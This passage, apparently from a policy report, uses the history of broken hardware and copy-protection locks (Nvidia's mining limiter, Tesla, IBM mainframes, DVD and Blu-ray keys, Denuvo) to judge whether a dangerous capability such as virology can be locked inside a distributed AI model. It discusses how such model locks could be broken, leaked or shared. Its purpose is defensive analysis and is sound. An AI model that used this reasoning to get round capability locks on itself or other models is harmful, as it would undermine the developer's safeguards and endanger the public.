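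Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it, and it had no expiry date. The damage was limited because some other checks in the driver still worked and it did not run on Linux, which industrial miners preferred. Still, Nvidia could not undo the mistake on cards it had already sold. Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 could earn about $5 a day.

Nvidia updated the limiter and in May 2021 extended it to newly made cards in three more models, as Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. It labelled them "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR; hash rate is the speed at which a card mines. Cards people already owned kept their full speed. By August, the mining software company NiceHash had found a way to reach about 70% of full speed on the restricted cards.

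### The theft of Nvidia's data

On February 23, 2022, Nvidia discovered that someone had broken into its systems. A group called Lapsus$ said it had taken more than a terabyte of data, including chip schematics and the source code for drivers and firmware. The group demanded that Nvidia remove the mining limiter, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Hackers who stole data from Nvidia demand the chipmaker remove cryptomining limitations* (2022). On March 1, it also demanded that Nvidia make its drivers open source. PortSwigger's *Nvidia hackers allegedly attempting to blackmail company into open-sourcing GPU drivers* reports that the group threatened to publish more files if Nvidia did not comply by that Friday.

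Nvidia had not agreed to anything by March 3, according to SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked*. The thieves also said they were selling a way to bypass the second version of the limiter.

The theft did cause harm. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters (2022) that the attackers had leaked employee credentials and proprietary information. SecurityWeek's *Credentials of 71,000 NVIDIA Employees Leaked Following Cyberattack* reports 71,000 email addresses and passwords in circulation. KitGuru pointed out that Nvidia had only about 20,000 employees, so many of the records were probably old or duplicated. The thieves also leaked two expired certificates that Nvidia had used to sign software. Windows still accepted them for drivers, which could help someone pass off malicious software as Nvidia's. Nvidia did not expect the incident to disrupt its business.

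The accidental driver release came 11 months before the theft, and NiceHash's partial bypass came about six months before it, so the theft caused neither. On May 7, 2022, about ten weeks after Nvidia discovered the break-in, NiceHash announced that its software could restore full mining speed on most of the restricted cards. Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* notes that the company did not reveal how it had done this. The stolen source code could have helped someone defeat the limiter, but no public evidence connects it to NiceHash, which had been making progress before the theft.

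The thieves' first demand points to another weakness, which is that Nvidia could lift the limit on every card with a new driver. Anyone who could force Nvidia to release that driver would not need to break the lock. A developer that can unlock a model for all its users at once might face similar pressure.

### The end of the limiter

Two recent cards had a third version of the limiter, which NiceHash's software could not yet unlock. Within two weeks, the company announced that it could restore 90% of their mining speed, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022).

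By then the limiter mattered less. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) notes that card prices had been falling since at least the beginning of the year. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and Nvidia's own driver removed the limiter the following month. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* reports a test in which one card's speed on a similar currency rose from 75 to 103 million calculations a second. The card had been capable of the higher speed all along, so a software change was enough to unlock it.

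The limiter had at least partly slowed miners for more than a year. It is hard to tell whether the limiter got more cards to gamers, because cryptocurrency prices and chip supply were changing at the same time.

### Comparing chips with AI models

AMD's customers took a risk when they unlocked a disabled core, because it might be broken. A developer can't rely on the same risk to deter people from unlocking a model's virology capability, because that capability has to work for the vetted laboratories that use it. An intruder who fully opens the lock gets the same working capability as the laboratories.

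Chips also limit how far an unlock can spread. Asus and NiceHash made unlocking easy, but every user still needed a suitable processor or graphics card, and each one had to be altered separately. AMD's lock held on a third of Phenom IIs, which still protected some of its sales. If a model's weights are public, one skilled person could remove the lock and post the altered file for everyone else to download, so a single failure may be enough to defeat the lock.

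The physical differences between chips have rough equivalents in models. The Athlon II X2, which has a two-core die, resembles a model that never learned virology. Fusing off AVX-512 resembles deleting a GRAM module before release, and hiding it with firmware resembles leaving the module in the file but switched off. The match is imperfect because an attacker with enough data can teach a model a missing ability, but software cannot add a core to a die.

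Nvidia's limiter worked more like the classifiers on Anthropic's Fable, but it ran on customers' own computers, so customers could keep the faulty driver as long as they liked. Anthropic, by contrast, could replace Fable's filter on its own servers. Nvidia's experience is therefore a better guide to filters shipped with a model than to filters on a hosted one.

These cases cannot show how often chip locks fail, because a lock that nobody opens is rarely reported. The stakes were also low. When Shimpi unlocked a $99 processor, AMD lost at most the $61 difference in price, and it had already said the publicity was good for sales. A developer could accept losses like that on a paid coding feature, but not on a capability that could help someone make a dangerous virus.

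## What happened to features unlocked by payment

Unlike AMD and Nvidia, which did not want customers to open their locks, some manufacturers sell products with a feature switched off and charge a fee to switch it on. Locket was meant for a similar business with chatbots, so these products are a close precedent for a paid lock on a model.

### How a payment switches hardware on

After the customer pays, the manufacturer typically sends a code or a small file that lists which features to activate on which device. To stop customers from writing their own, it adds a digital signature made with a private key, and the device checks the signature with the matching public key. If a customer changes "two processors" to "ten", or copies the file to a machine with another serial number, the check fails.

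Forging a valid signature is practically impossible while the private key stays secret, so attackers try to bypass the check. The check usually runs on a device the customer owns, and an owner who gains control of the checking software no longer needs a valid signature.

Online activation requires contact with the manufacturer's servers. A single contact at the time of purchase lets the manufacturer refuse a code that someone has already used. If the licence expires, the customer has to renew it, and the manufacturer can refuse if something looks wrong. Between contacts, however, the customer still has the complete hardware. The manufacturer keeps full control only of features that run on its own servers, as a developer does with a hosted model.

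### Intel's two attempts

Intel launched its Upgrade Service in September 2010 with a cheap desktop processor, the Pentium G6951. For $50, the buyer got an activation code to enter in a Windows program. The code unlocked another megabyte of cache memory, as well as hyper-threading, which lets each core work on two streams of instructions at once. The upgraded chip was almost as good as Intel's Core i3-530. But the i3-530 cost only about $15 more than the Pentium, so the upgrade was poor value for anyone who could have bought the i3-530 at the start.

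Intel extended the service to four newer processors in 2011 and closed it later that year. TechRadar describes the reaction of the press and enthusiasts as "swift and hostile".

Intel then tried again with server processors, whose buyers are mostly businesses. It unveiled the plan in 2021 as Software Defined Silicon and later renamed it Intel On Demand, according to TechSpot. Its fourth-generation Xeon processors contained accelerators, circuits that speed up particular jobs such as analysing or encrypting data. Customers could pay once to activate an accelerator permanently or pay according to use. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that critics objected to paying a second time for circuits already in the chips they had bought.

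Intel now appears to have ended On Demand. In November 2025 it archived the public repository for the supporting software, and it has removed most of the documentation from its website. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* notes that the feature is missing from the newer Xeon 6 and 600-series processors. Intel is also retiring some processors from the generation that introduced On Demand, and a notice from Intel (2026) gives September 26, 2025 as the last order date.

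These features failed commercially. Reports of their end attribute it to buyers' dislike of the idea, and none mentions a broken lock. That is weak evidence that the locks were strong, because Tom's Hardware doubts that On Demand ever found many customers, and few people try to break the lock on a feature that few want. An AI developer could have the same commercial problem even if its lock worked perfectly.

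### Oscilloscopes that owners upgraded for free

The locks on some cheap oscilloscopes failed as security. An oscilloscope displays an electrical signal as a graph, and its bandwidth determines how fast a signal it can measure accurately. The Chinese manufacturer Rigol sold the 50 MHz DS1052E and the more expensive 100 MHz DS1102E, which had essentially the same hardware. In 2010 hobbyists worked out how to turn the cheaper model into the more expensive one.

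Rigol's later DS1054Z oscilloscope accepted paid codes that unlocked more bandwidth and signal-analysis functions. Owners learned to generate working codes without paying. They needed physical access to their own device but no access to Rigol's systems.

An oscilloscope can work for years without contacting its manufacturer, so Rigol could not reliably reverse the upgrades on instruments it had already sold. It could only change the software on new ones and hope that existing owners would install updates. Once a method was public, other owners of the same model could use it with very little effort or expense. They could generally expect the extra bandwidth to work, unlike a disabled AMD core.

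### Tesla's rear seat heaters

Each Tesla stores a list of the features its owner has paid for, including the rear seat heaters, the level of driver assistance, and how much of the battery the car may use. *Tesla Hackers Find 'Unpatchable' Jailbreak to Unlock Paid Features for Free* (Stumpf, 2023) mentions another of these features, a $2,000 upgrade that cuts half a second from some cars' 0–60 mph time.

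Three doctoral students at the Technical University of Berlin and an independent researcher tested how well Tesla protected this list. Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues (2023) point out in *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023* that earlier attacks on Teslas mostly came from outsiders trying to get into someone else's car. They studied an attacker who owns the car and wants to use it in ways Tesla does not allow. Werling told TechCrunch that "we're actually the insider, we own the car" (quoted in InsideEVs, *Hackers Jailbreak Tesla Model 3, Unlock Free Heated Rear Seats*).

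The researchers took control of the computer that runs the car's touchscreen and used it to activate the rear seat heaters, a $300 option. They lost control of the computer whenever it restarted, but the changed setting remained. Engadget's *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full Self-Driving for free* mentions unlocking Tesla's much more valuable driver assistance package, but the researchers said they would need to do more work to test this.

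They also extracted the credentials the car uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers, along with private data such as contacts, places visited and Wi-Fi passwords. The same computer protected this information and controlled access to a $300 feature. A lock on a minor feature can therefore give owners a reason to attack a system that also protects something more important. An AI developer that used the same mechanism to sell a programming feature and to restrict virology would run a similar risk.

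The attack required physical access to each car. Tesla could not remove the underlying weakness with a software update, because it was in a chip made by AMD. According to InsideEVs, only replacing the hardware would stop the attack.

Although the flaw in the chip was permanent, Tesla could still protect the seat heaters through software. It told the researchers that from release 2022.44 onwards, the car accepts a change to the seat heater setting only with a valid signature. A separate part of the car's electronics manages the setting, so an attacker who controls the touchscreen computer would still need to find another weakness. The demonstration worked because the researchers' car had older software.

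Tesla could add this second barrier because the car had another component the attacker did not control. Someone who downloads a model's weights can choose the computer and the software that run them. The licensed chip in LLA is meant to be such a separate component, but it locks the whole model.

### Buyers' resentment as a motive

Werling and colleagues conclude that "soft-locking hardware features increases hacking incentives". Price is part of the incentive, but customers also resent paying to use something they already have. BMW provoked this reaction in 2022 by charging a subscription for heated seats in some countries, even though the heaters were already in the cars. TechRadar's *An unpatchable AMD chip flaw is jailbreaking Tesla cars* mentioned those subscriptions when it reported the Berlin attack. More than three years after BMW's scheme made headlines, a reader commenting on the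 Tom's Hardware article about Intel still complained about the "BMW seat warmer subscription fiasco".

This is stronger evidence of resentment than of resentment leading to attacks. Werling and colleagues also list curiosity among the reasons to break into a car, and as security researchers they are not typical customers. Still, resentment gives ordinary owners a reason to use a bypass once someone else has found it.

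The public would probably resent a lock on advanced virology much less than a lock on a paid feature, since few people want help with advanced virology and the reason for the lock is easy to understand. A lock that also blocks harmless work could cause more trouble, as Anthropic's filters did when they interrupted routine programming.

### Mainframes with spare processors

IBM has a similar arrangement that seems to have worked much better. It makes mainframes, large computers that banks and other big organisations use to process financial and corporate data. IBM often delivers a mainframe with more processors than the customer has bought, and the customer can pay to activate the rest. IBM's *Capacity on Demand User's Guide* (2025) says that the activation can be permanent or temporary, for example to handle a seasonal peak or to replace a machine lost in a disaster. The locked part can be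 very large. In one of the guide's examples, a machine provides 278 units of capacity when set to use one processor and 2,253 when set to use ten.

After a customer signs the relevant agreements, IBM enables the machine for ordering. The customer then orders a record, a file that specifies how much capacity the machine may activate and for how long, installs it, and activates the capacity when needed. With On/Off Capacity on Demand, a customer can double the processing capacity it has bought. The record is valid for up to 180 days, though the customer can extend it, and the machine switches off the extra capacity automatically when the record expires. Under the pay-afterwards version, the record is free and the customer pays for each 24-hour period of use.

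IBM calculates these charges from configuration data that the machine reports. Before selling the machine, a customer must remove the activation records and send IBM a final report.

Some of the rules depend entirely on this reporting. IBM's Flexible Capacity scheme lets a customer move processing capacity it owns from one site to another, for example to avoid a hurricane. Both sites may run the capacity for up to 24 hours during the move, and then the customer must switch it off at the original site. A machine at one site has no obvious way to verify that the machine at the other has been shut down, so IBM requires monitoring of every participating machine. If automatic reporting is on, each configuration change reaches IBM within 24 hours. Otherwise, the customer must upload the data every month.

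There seem to be no public reports of customers activating this capacity without permission, but it may have happened without being reported. A bank would have little reason to publicise a breach, and IBM could settle the matter privately. IBM's *License Agreement for Machine Code* (2015) says that use beyond what IBM has authorised "is subject to additional charges", so IBM might respond to a breach only by billing the customer.

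### The workaround that IBM stopped

A dispute over another lock on the same mainframes helps explain why customers comply. IBM also sells specialty engines, processors that are cheaper to use but are allowed to run only certain kinds of work. In June 2009 a small company, Neon Enterprise Software, released zPrime, a program that moved much more of a customer's ordinary work onto these processors. Neon promised savings of 20% or more on annual mainframe hardware and software costs (Taft, 2011, *NEON Settles Mainframe Software Lawsuit with IBM*). *Neon Pulls Disputed Software, Ends Suit Against IBM* (Vanderford, 2011) reports that zPrime let users avoid tens of millions of dollars in fees.

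One product could therefore let many customers bypass the restriction. According to Silicon UK, Neon said more than 50 customers had expressed interest in zPrime and some had tested it. IBM warned customers that it might sue them if they used zPrime. Neon sued IBM in December 2009, claiming that these threats were anticompetitive, and IBM countersued the following month.

The case ended on May 31, 2011, almost two years after zPrime's release. Neon agreed to stop selling the program, terminate its customers' licences and, once customers had stopped using it, give IBM the source code and destroy its own copies. In an announcement quoted by Taft, Neon said the court had ruled that IBM's contracts prohibited both running unauthorised work on the specialty engines and using software to get around IBM's technical protections. IBM's contracts therefore took zPrime off the market after its technical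 protections had failed to keep it off.

### Why mainframe customers keep paying

The ruling supports the view that contracts protect IBM's locked capacity, but contracts alone do not explain why customers turned down zPrime before the case ended, when the contracts' meaning was still in dispute. eWeek's *Neon Amends IBM Mainframe Complaint* reports Neon's argument that the contracts did not limit which work could run on the specialty engines. According to Neon, Federal Express and Experian nevertheless decided against zPrime because of threats from IBM.

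Neon blamed customers' dependence on IBM, which it said IBM was using as a "massive hammer". It argued that customers with an alternative would have told IBM to "pound sand", according to Silicon UK's *Neon Expands Mainframe Complaint Against IBM*. Neon had an interest in describing IBM this way, but IBM's licence supports the point. The licence covers the basic code that makes the processors run, and IBM provides fixes only for machines under warranty, maintenance or a separate agreement. If a customer breaks the terms, IBM may end the licence and the customer must then destroy its copies of the code, a risk few banks would take to save on fees.

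The small number of customers probably made enforcement easier for IBM. Neon's complaint cited at least nine cases in which IBM had warned customers away. Nvidia could hardly have contacted every cryptocurrency miner. IBM's customers still had a motive to get around the restriction, because each could save a lot of money.

Audits are harder to assess. The licence lets IBM and an independent auditor demand records and enter the customer's premises until two years after the licence ends. That should discourage secret workarounds, but Neon advertised zPrime openly, so IBM did not need an audit to discover it. A permanent connection does not seem essential either, because IBM offers temporary capacity to mainframes that cannot download records from its support system.

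The evidence therefore suggests that IBM deters theft of extra capacity mainly through contracts and customers' dependence on the company, which work well because IBM knows who its customers are. Customers are also less tempted to steal capacity because they can get it legitimately fairly easily.

An AI developer could use similar measures with a vetted laboratory that runs its own copy of a model. It could require usage reports, reserve the right to inspect, and provide updates only to laboratories that comply. These measures would not restrain a thief or an anonymous person who downloads an open-weight model. They also work much better for unpaid fees than for dangerous knowledge, because IBM can bill a customer later for unauthorised capacity, but a developer could not undo the release of a virology capability. A mainframe's processors also stay in the machine, whereas a laboratory employee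 could copy a model's weights to a computer that sends no reports.

### Comparing the cases

The customer held the hardware in all of these cases, so none is equivalent to a hosted model. Capacity on demand comes closest, because IBM continues to receive reports and can refuse further service, but it is more like a model that a developer installs in a known customer's data centre. Tesla also stays in contact with its cars and can change their software, but the attacker is one of many private owners. Rigol's oscilloscopes are most like an open-weight model, because owners could use a published bypass without the manufacturer's involvement.

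| Case | Who held the device | Online activation or checks | Did one break serve everyone? | Outcome | Closest AI arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Upgrade Service | Consumers | Activation code bought from Intel | No break reported | Closed in 2011 after hostile reactions | Distributed |
| Intel On Demand | Mostly businesses | Licence from Intel, with a pay-per-use option | No break reported | Apparently abandoned by late 2025 | Distributed to business customers |
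| Rigol oscilloscopes | Hobbyists and engineers | None needed for normal use | Largely, for owners of the same model | Owners got paid features for free | Distributed, like open weights |
| Tesla rear seat heaters | Car owners | Settings stored in the car; Tesla could send updates | No; each car required physical access | Researchers unlocked them; Tesla added a signature check | Distributed, with updates from the developer |
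| IBM specialty engines | Large organisations | Mainly contracts and technical restrictions | Yes; any mainframe customer could buy zPrime | Neon withdrew zPrime after almost two years | Distributed to known customers |
| IBM capacity on demand | Large organisations | Downloaded records and usage reports, with offline alternatives | No break reported | Has largely held | Distributed to known customers, with some of the control of hosting |

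## What happened to copy protection

Someone who removes the protection from a film can make as many copies as they like, whereas a customer who unlocks a spare processor still has only one mainframe. Model files are as easy to copy as films, so the decades that film studios, game publishers and console makers have spent trying to control copying are a useful guide to what might happen if a developer distributed a model with a dangerous ability locked inside.

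### Why the customer ends up with the key

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. It works very well when a sender and a receiver both want to keep a message from a third person. A studio that sells encrypted films has a harder problem, because the buyer is also the person it wants to prevent from copying them. The buyer's player must contain a key to decrypt the film and show it. Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that enforces a seller's rules after the sale, and it usually has to hide a working key in a machine that the customer owns and can take apart.

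A developer has the same problem if the public version of a model needs the restricted weights to run. This is true of Tiered Language Models and of a model trained to refuse virology questions.

If the virology sits in a separate module, as it does in GRAM, the developer could do better by encrypting the module with a standard modern cipher and sending the key only to vetted laboratories. As long as the key stayed secret, the public would have a file it could not read. That is nearly as safe as not having the module, but the developer would have little reason to send the public the file. The laboratories would have both the module and the key, so an employee who could run the model could probably also save a decrypted copy.

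Hosting avoids the problem, because customers receive the model's answers and never its weights.

### The argument that one break serves everyone

In 2002, Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, explained why they expected copy protection to keep failing. All four worked at Microsoft, which had an interest in making it succeed. They used the word "darknet" for all the ways in which people share copies and passwords, from file-sharing networks to discs passed between friends. Their argument rests on three assumptions:

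1. Some users of any widely distributed work will have it in a form they can copy.
2. Users will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link the users to one another.

Any protection system will leak popular works. Most customers have no idea how to defeat it, but a few experts do, and everyone else can download what the experts release.

Biddle and colleagues call a system weak if it is "break once, break everywhere", meaning that what someone learns by breaking one copy of the player can be used to break all the others. In a strong system, each player has to be broken separately. Even a strong system can't protect a particular film once someone breaks one player, because that player can produce an unprotected copy that works on any machine.

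How much this matters depends on how fast copies spread. Even a weak system would be highly effective if people shared files only within small, isolated groups of friends, but once everyone could get every file instantly, even a sophisticated one would be useless. When Biddle and colleagues were writing, music already spread easily over the internet, but only very determined people downloaded films. Faster connections soon made films easy to download too.

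### Whether the argument applies to a model

Most of what happened to copy protection also applies to locked AI models. At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 GB, about as much as four dual-layer Blu-ray discs. That is a long download but not a serious barrier. Once someone breaks the lock, they have an unlocked file that others can download and use without breaking anything themselves. If the lock depends on a secret key, people may only need to share the key.

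A leaked model is harder to use than a copied film, because nearly everyone owns a device that can play a film, whereas running a large model takes expensive chips. This would keep many casual users away, but an attacker with some money could rent the chips, and smaller models run on an ordinary computer.

The first assumption concerns works sold to "thousands or millions of practically anonymous users". Biddle and colleagues set aside military and industrial secrets, which few people hold, and they thought goods sold to companies were less at risk because companies mostly try to obey the law. Their argument applies directly to an open-weight model and much less to one installed at five vetted laboratories. The developer knows who those laboratories are, and possibly none of them wants to leak the model. But if one copy leaks, the model becomes a widely distributed work like any other.

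The second assumption also needs adjusting. Copy protection fails commercially when large numbers of people want free films. Very few people want help with dangerous virology, so a leaked model might be shared less for that purpose. However, unlike a studio facing a handful of pirates, a developer cannot safely ignore a handful of people who want to make a virus.

### DVDs and the keys that nobody could usefully replace

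The Content Scramble System, introduced around 1996, encrypted films on DVD. Each manufacturer's players held a key, and each disc carried information that let any of those keys decrypt the film. One software player had left its key poorly protected, and in October 1999 three programmers released DeCSS, a free program that decrypted DVDs.

The industry could have stopped supporting that one key on new discs. But the cipher was weak, with keys only 40 bits long, and people soon worked out other manufacturers' keys too. Replacing all of them would have left millions of players unable to show new films.

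The industry filed numerous lawsuits in the United States, and a Norwegian court tried and acquitted Jon Lech Johansen, the only publicly named developer of DeCSS. Meanwhile, the program spread through websites and newsgroups, and people printed its code on T-shirts. DVDs still succeeded "beyond the wildest expectations of the industry", according to Biddle and colleagues. Broken copy protection need not ruin a business, since most customers may keep paying.

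### High-definition discs and successive lost keys

The next generation of discs, HD DVD and Blu-ray, reached shops in 2006 with a much better system, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS). AACS used a standard cipher with 128-bit keys. It also let the licensing body revoke a compromised player, so that the player could not open future discs.

Each player holds its own selection from a large tree of keys. A new disc includes a block of encrypted entries, arranged so that every player can find one it can open unless the licensing body has revoked that player. Listing every permitted player would take far too much space, but the tree lets one entry serve a very large group. After *r* revocations, a disc needs at most:

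entries on the disc = 2*r* − 1

Ten revocations therefore need no more than 19 entries, whether there are ten thousand players or a billion.

People defeated the copy protection by extracting keys from the players, without breaking the encryption itself. By the end of 2006 someone had released a tool for copying protected discs, and in February 2007 a hobbyist found a key that worked on every disc released so far. The licensing body revoked the affected software players and had their makers issue updates. It also sent legal letters to websites that had published the key, which prompted many more people to publish it. In May, about a week before the first discs with a replacement key went on sale, people reported extracting the new key from a preview copy. Later keys leaked too.

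AACS was an improvement because the industry could respond to a leaked key without replacing everyone's player. But each response protected only new discs, and attackers could start on the next key as soon as they had a player that used it.

### One master secret behind every cable

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), developed by Intel, encrypts video as it travels from a player to a screen. Before sending anything, the player checks that the screen has valid keys. Every device has different keys, and the licensing body can revoke a device whose keys become public.

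However, the licensing body calculated all of these keys from one master secret. Researchers warned in 2001 that someone who collected the keys of enough devices could work out the secret. In September 2010 an anonymous person published it, and Intel confirmed it was genuine. Anyone with the secret could calculate new keys that looked legitimate, so revoking one set achieved nothing.

The immediate harm seems to have been limited. Intel pointed out that using the master key would probably mean making a chip, and people who wanted to copy films already had easier ways to do it. But a developer that plans to give each laboratory its own key would face the same problem if it derived every key from one secret, because the individual keys would offer no protection once that secret was out.

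### How Sony exposed its own signing key

The PlayStation 3 would run only programs that Sony had digitally signed. In principle this avoids the problem that defeated DVD encryption, because the private key never leaves the company.

The console's copy protection lasted about four years. In December 2010, a group of hackers called fail0verflow announced that Sony had repeatedly used the same random number to produce its signatures. The method needs a new random number for each signature, so this mistake let outsiders calculate private keys from Sony's published signatures. In January 2011 George Hotz, already known for unlocking the iPhone, published one of the console's root keys, on which other checks depended.

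Sony changed its later software and consoles, but an update could not replace a root key that the existing hardware was built to trust. Sony sued Hotz, who settled that April and agreed not to tamper with its products again, but the key stayed public.

Sony may also have given people a reason to attack the console. Earlier in 2010 it had removed the option to install the Linux operating system, which some owners had bought the console to use. The researchers who unlocked a Tesla similarly warned that restricting what owners can do gives them a motive to break in.

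The mathematics behind Sony's signatures was sound, so checking it would not have revealed the error. Anyone assessing a model lock should therefore ask who has tested the finished software, including the part that generates the keys. If software chose the keys for a Tiered Language Model badly, the enormous number of possible keys would not help.

| System | Where the secret was | What became public | Could the owner replace it? | Result |
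|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD encryption, 1999 | In every licensed player | Player keys and a free decryption program | Not without abandoning existing players | Copying became easy, but DVDs kept selling |
| AACS, from 2006 | In every player, with a different set of keys in each | One key after another | Yes, but only for new discs | Replacement keys leaked too |
| HDCP, 2010 | In every device, all derived from one master secret | The master secret | No; it required a new design | Revocation stopped working |
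| PlayStation 3, 2010–2011 | At Sony | Private signing keys | Partly, in later software and consoles | Owners of existing consoles could run unauthorised software |

### Revoking keys and tracing copies

A developer that distributes a locked model could learn from these failures by giving each laboratory a separate key. Biddle and colleagues similarly argue that a pay-television broadcaster's potential losses grow with the number of customers who share a key. They thought cable companies were safer than satellite companies because it was cheaper for them to send different signals to small groups.

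If each laboratory had a separate key, the developer could trace a key that turned up online to the laboratory it came from, and leave that laboratory out of the next release without disturbing the others. But the leaked key would still open the version it was made for. Revoking a key protects a studio's new films but not its old ones. Similarly, it would protect a developer's next model, but the old model would stay as capable as it was on the day of the leak.

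Separate keys also don't identify anyone who shares the unlocked model without the key. To do that, the developer would need to mark the copies themselves, which Biddle and colleagues call fingerprinting. The seller makes a small, hidden change to each copy, different for every buyer, and can then tell whose copy has appeared on a file-sharing network. Irdeto, a company that sells protection for games, introduced such a product in 2024, aimed mainly at leaks before release. In its announcement, carried in TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Denuvo*, the company describes the marks as a deterrent.

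Fingerprinting marks each buyer's copy differently. Biddle and colleagues found it more promising than watermarks that media players are supposed to detect, because the seller can keep the whole method secret. Someone who tries to remove a fingerprint also can't easily tell whether they have succeeded. But several buyers can compare their copies, find the differences and blur them. Detection is statistical, so the seller sometimes accuses the wrong person, and producing a separate version for every buyer costs money.

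Some of these objections are weaker for AI models. A developer supplying five laboratories needs only five marked copies, and laboratories that have signed contracts are less likely than film pirates to compare their copies. Tracing would probably discourage a careless or mildly tempted employee. It would do less against an intruder, because the mark would identify the laboratory that was robbed rather than the intruder.

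Tracing works only after a leak, and revocation affects only what the developer sends out later. Neither can delete a copy that has already leaked.

### Games that need protection for only a few weeks

Some sellers never expected a permanent lock. Denuvo, a DRM system for computer games owned by Irdeto, is meant to protect a game during the weeks after release, when it sells best. It ties each copy to the buyer's computer and spreads its checks through the game's code.

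Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* describes how long Denuvo's protection for games has held up. Crackers, the people who break such protection, took about a month to defeat the first version in 2014. A later version held for about a year and a half, but in 2017 crackers were again releasing cracked copies of games on the day they came out. Denuvo improved again, and from 2020 to 2025 the great majority of protected games stayed uncracked. Only two crackers seem to have been working on Denuvo in those years, so it may have lasted partly because hardly anyone had the skill and patience to attack it.

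The best evidence on what copy protection is worth comes from William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina. heise's *Games* reports that he studied 86 Denuvo games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Comparing cracked games with uncracked ones can be misleading because crackers might choose the most popular games, but Volckmann found that neither price nor user ratings explained which games were cracked quickly. He therefore treated the timing of a crack as roughly random and estimated what each cracked game would have earned without the crack.

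WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) gives his estimates:

| When crackers defeat the protection | Estimated loss of total revenue |
|---|---|
| Release week | About 20% |
| Six weeks after release | About 5% |
| Twelve weeks after release | Nearly zero |

A simple calculation helps to explain the pattern. If a crack takes away about a fifth of all later sales, then:

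loss = 20% × share of revenue still to come

A loss of 5% at six weeks would mean that about a quarter of the revenue was still to come. By twelve weeks, hardly any revenue is left to protect. Volckmann concluded that publishers have little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months, especially since it can cause technical problems and many players dislike it.

His estimate could be too high or too low if crackers respond to something he could not measure, such as excitement before a release. It is still far better evidence than the industry's own figures. DSOGaming reported that Irdeto counted 355,664 illegal downloads of an unnamed sports game in the two weeks after someone cracked it, and put the potential loss at $21,336,283. That is the number of downloads multiplied by a price of $59.99. Techdirt objected that this treats every download as a lost sale, although many people who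 take a free game would never have bought it.

Volckmann's result also qualifies one of Biddle and colleagues' predictions. They expected sellers to earn more from unprotected works, because protection makes the legal copy less convenient than the pirated one. For new games, protection appears to pay for a while despite the inconvenience. Some players buy the game because they don't want to wait for a crack.

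### How Denuvo stood in 2026

Denuvo's protection became much weaker about three years after the period Volckmann studied. In December 2025 a group called MKDev demonstrated a new bypass, which leaves the protection in the game but gets around its checks. Others soon used the method on more games. According to Tom's Hardware, a bypass for *Resident Evil Requiem* appeared within an hour of release, and *Crimson Desert* was circulating on its first day. DSOGaming reported that people could play *Pragmata* the day before it came out.

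Crackers used to have to redo much of the work for each game that Denuvo protected. Then a bypass that worked on many games brought Denuvo much closer to "break once, break everywhere". HotHardware described reports that people had cracked or bypassed every single-player game Denuvo protected, except virtual-reality titles.

The bypass could leave its users' computers exposed to attackers. Some players preferred to wait for a conventional crack, which removes the protection from the game's code and still takes considerable work. Notebookcheck reported new cracks for six games, none of which had come out in 2026. According to TechSpot, Irdeto said it was developing a countermeasure and that the new version would not slow games down.

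Denuvo also sued a cracker known as voices38 in California in September 2026 over at least 26 games, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026). It did not know who voices38 was and could list only online accounts. The cracker had released more cracked games since Denuvo drew up the list, and replied on Reddit that "everything will continue as normal". Two weeks later, a group behind many of the bypasses reportedly disbanded after one member expressed concern about legal action, according to TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026). By November 28, Denuvo had still not identified voices38 and was seeking information from internet providers and cryptocurrency services, according to Sobiraj's *Denuvo versus voices38* (2026).

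The lawsuit may have slowed the release of new bypasses, but it did not remove the existing ones. A publisher launching a game in early 2026 could not have known that protection that had often lasted for years would now last an hour. Volckmann had found nothing about a game that predicted how soon its protection would be cracked, and this time the change came from a new method of attack.

### What a delay is worth for a dangerous capability

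A short delay helps a game publisher because its losses from a crack come mostly in the first few weeks. By Volckmann's figures, protection that lasts six weeks saves three quarters of the revenue that an immediate crack would cost. The harm from a dangerous capability may be spread over a much longer time. If a virology capability stays dangerous for five years, a six-week delay removes only about 2% of that period.

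People who want the capability may also be more patient than people who want a game. Delaying a crack earns the publisher money because impatient players can buy the game instead. Someone planning to make a virus has no legal version to buy and can wait for the lock to fail. The delay postpones the harm but may prevent very little of it.

The time could be worth much more if defenders use it. Anthropic gave an earlier Mythos model to organisations that maintain important software, which let them look for flaws before comparable tools became widely available. A few weeks may be enough to fix a serious flaw, though many computers will go without the fix for longer. Defences against a new virus, such as a vaccine or better disease surveillance, take months or years to develop, so a few extra weeks would make little difference unless the work was already under way.

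Delay also matters more if the same ability will soon be available elsewhere. If anyone will be able to download another model with that ability in six months, a six-week delay covers nearly a quarter of the time during which the locked model adds to the risk. This is a reasonable argument for distributing a model with an imperfect lock when the locked ability is only slightly ahead of what everyone has, but a poor one when nobody else can match it.

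In either case, the developer would need some idea of how long the lock will last, and Denuvo's record suggests that the developer can't know this in advance. The developer might not even find out when the lock is broken, because game crackers usually announce their success to get credit, while someone who unlocked a model to cause harm would have good reason to keep quiet.

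## Counting the people who can open the lock

Crackers had to defeat Denuvo before they could play a game for free, but an employee, contractor or vetted customer may be able to use a restricted capability just by logging in, however strong the lock is against outsiders. The number of people with this access depends partly on whether the developer keeps one model or several.

### Three powers an insider can have

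An insider may be able to misuse any of three powers:

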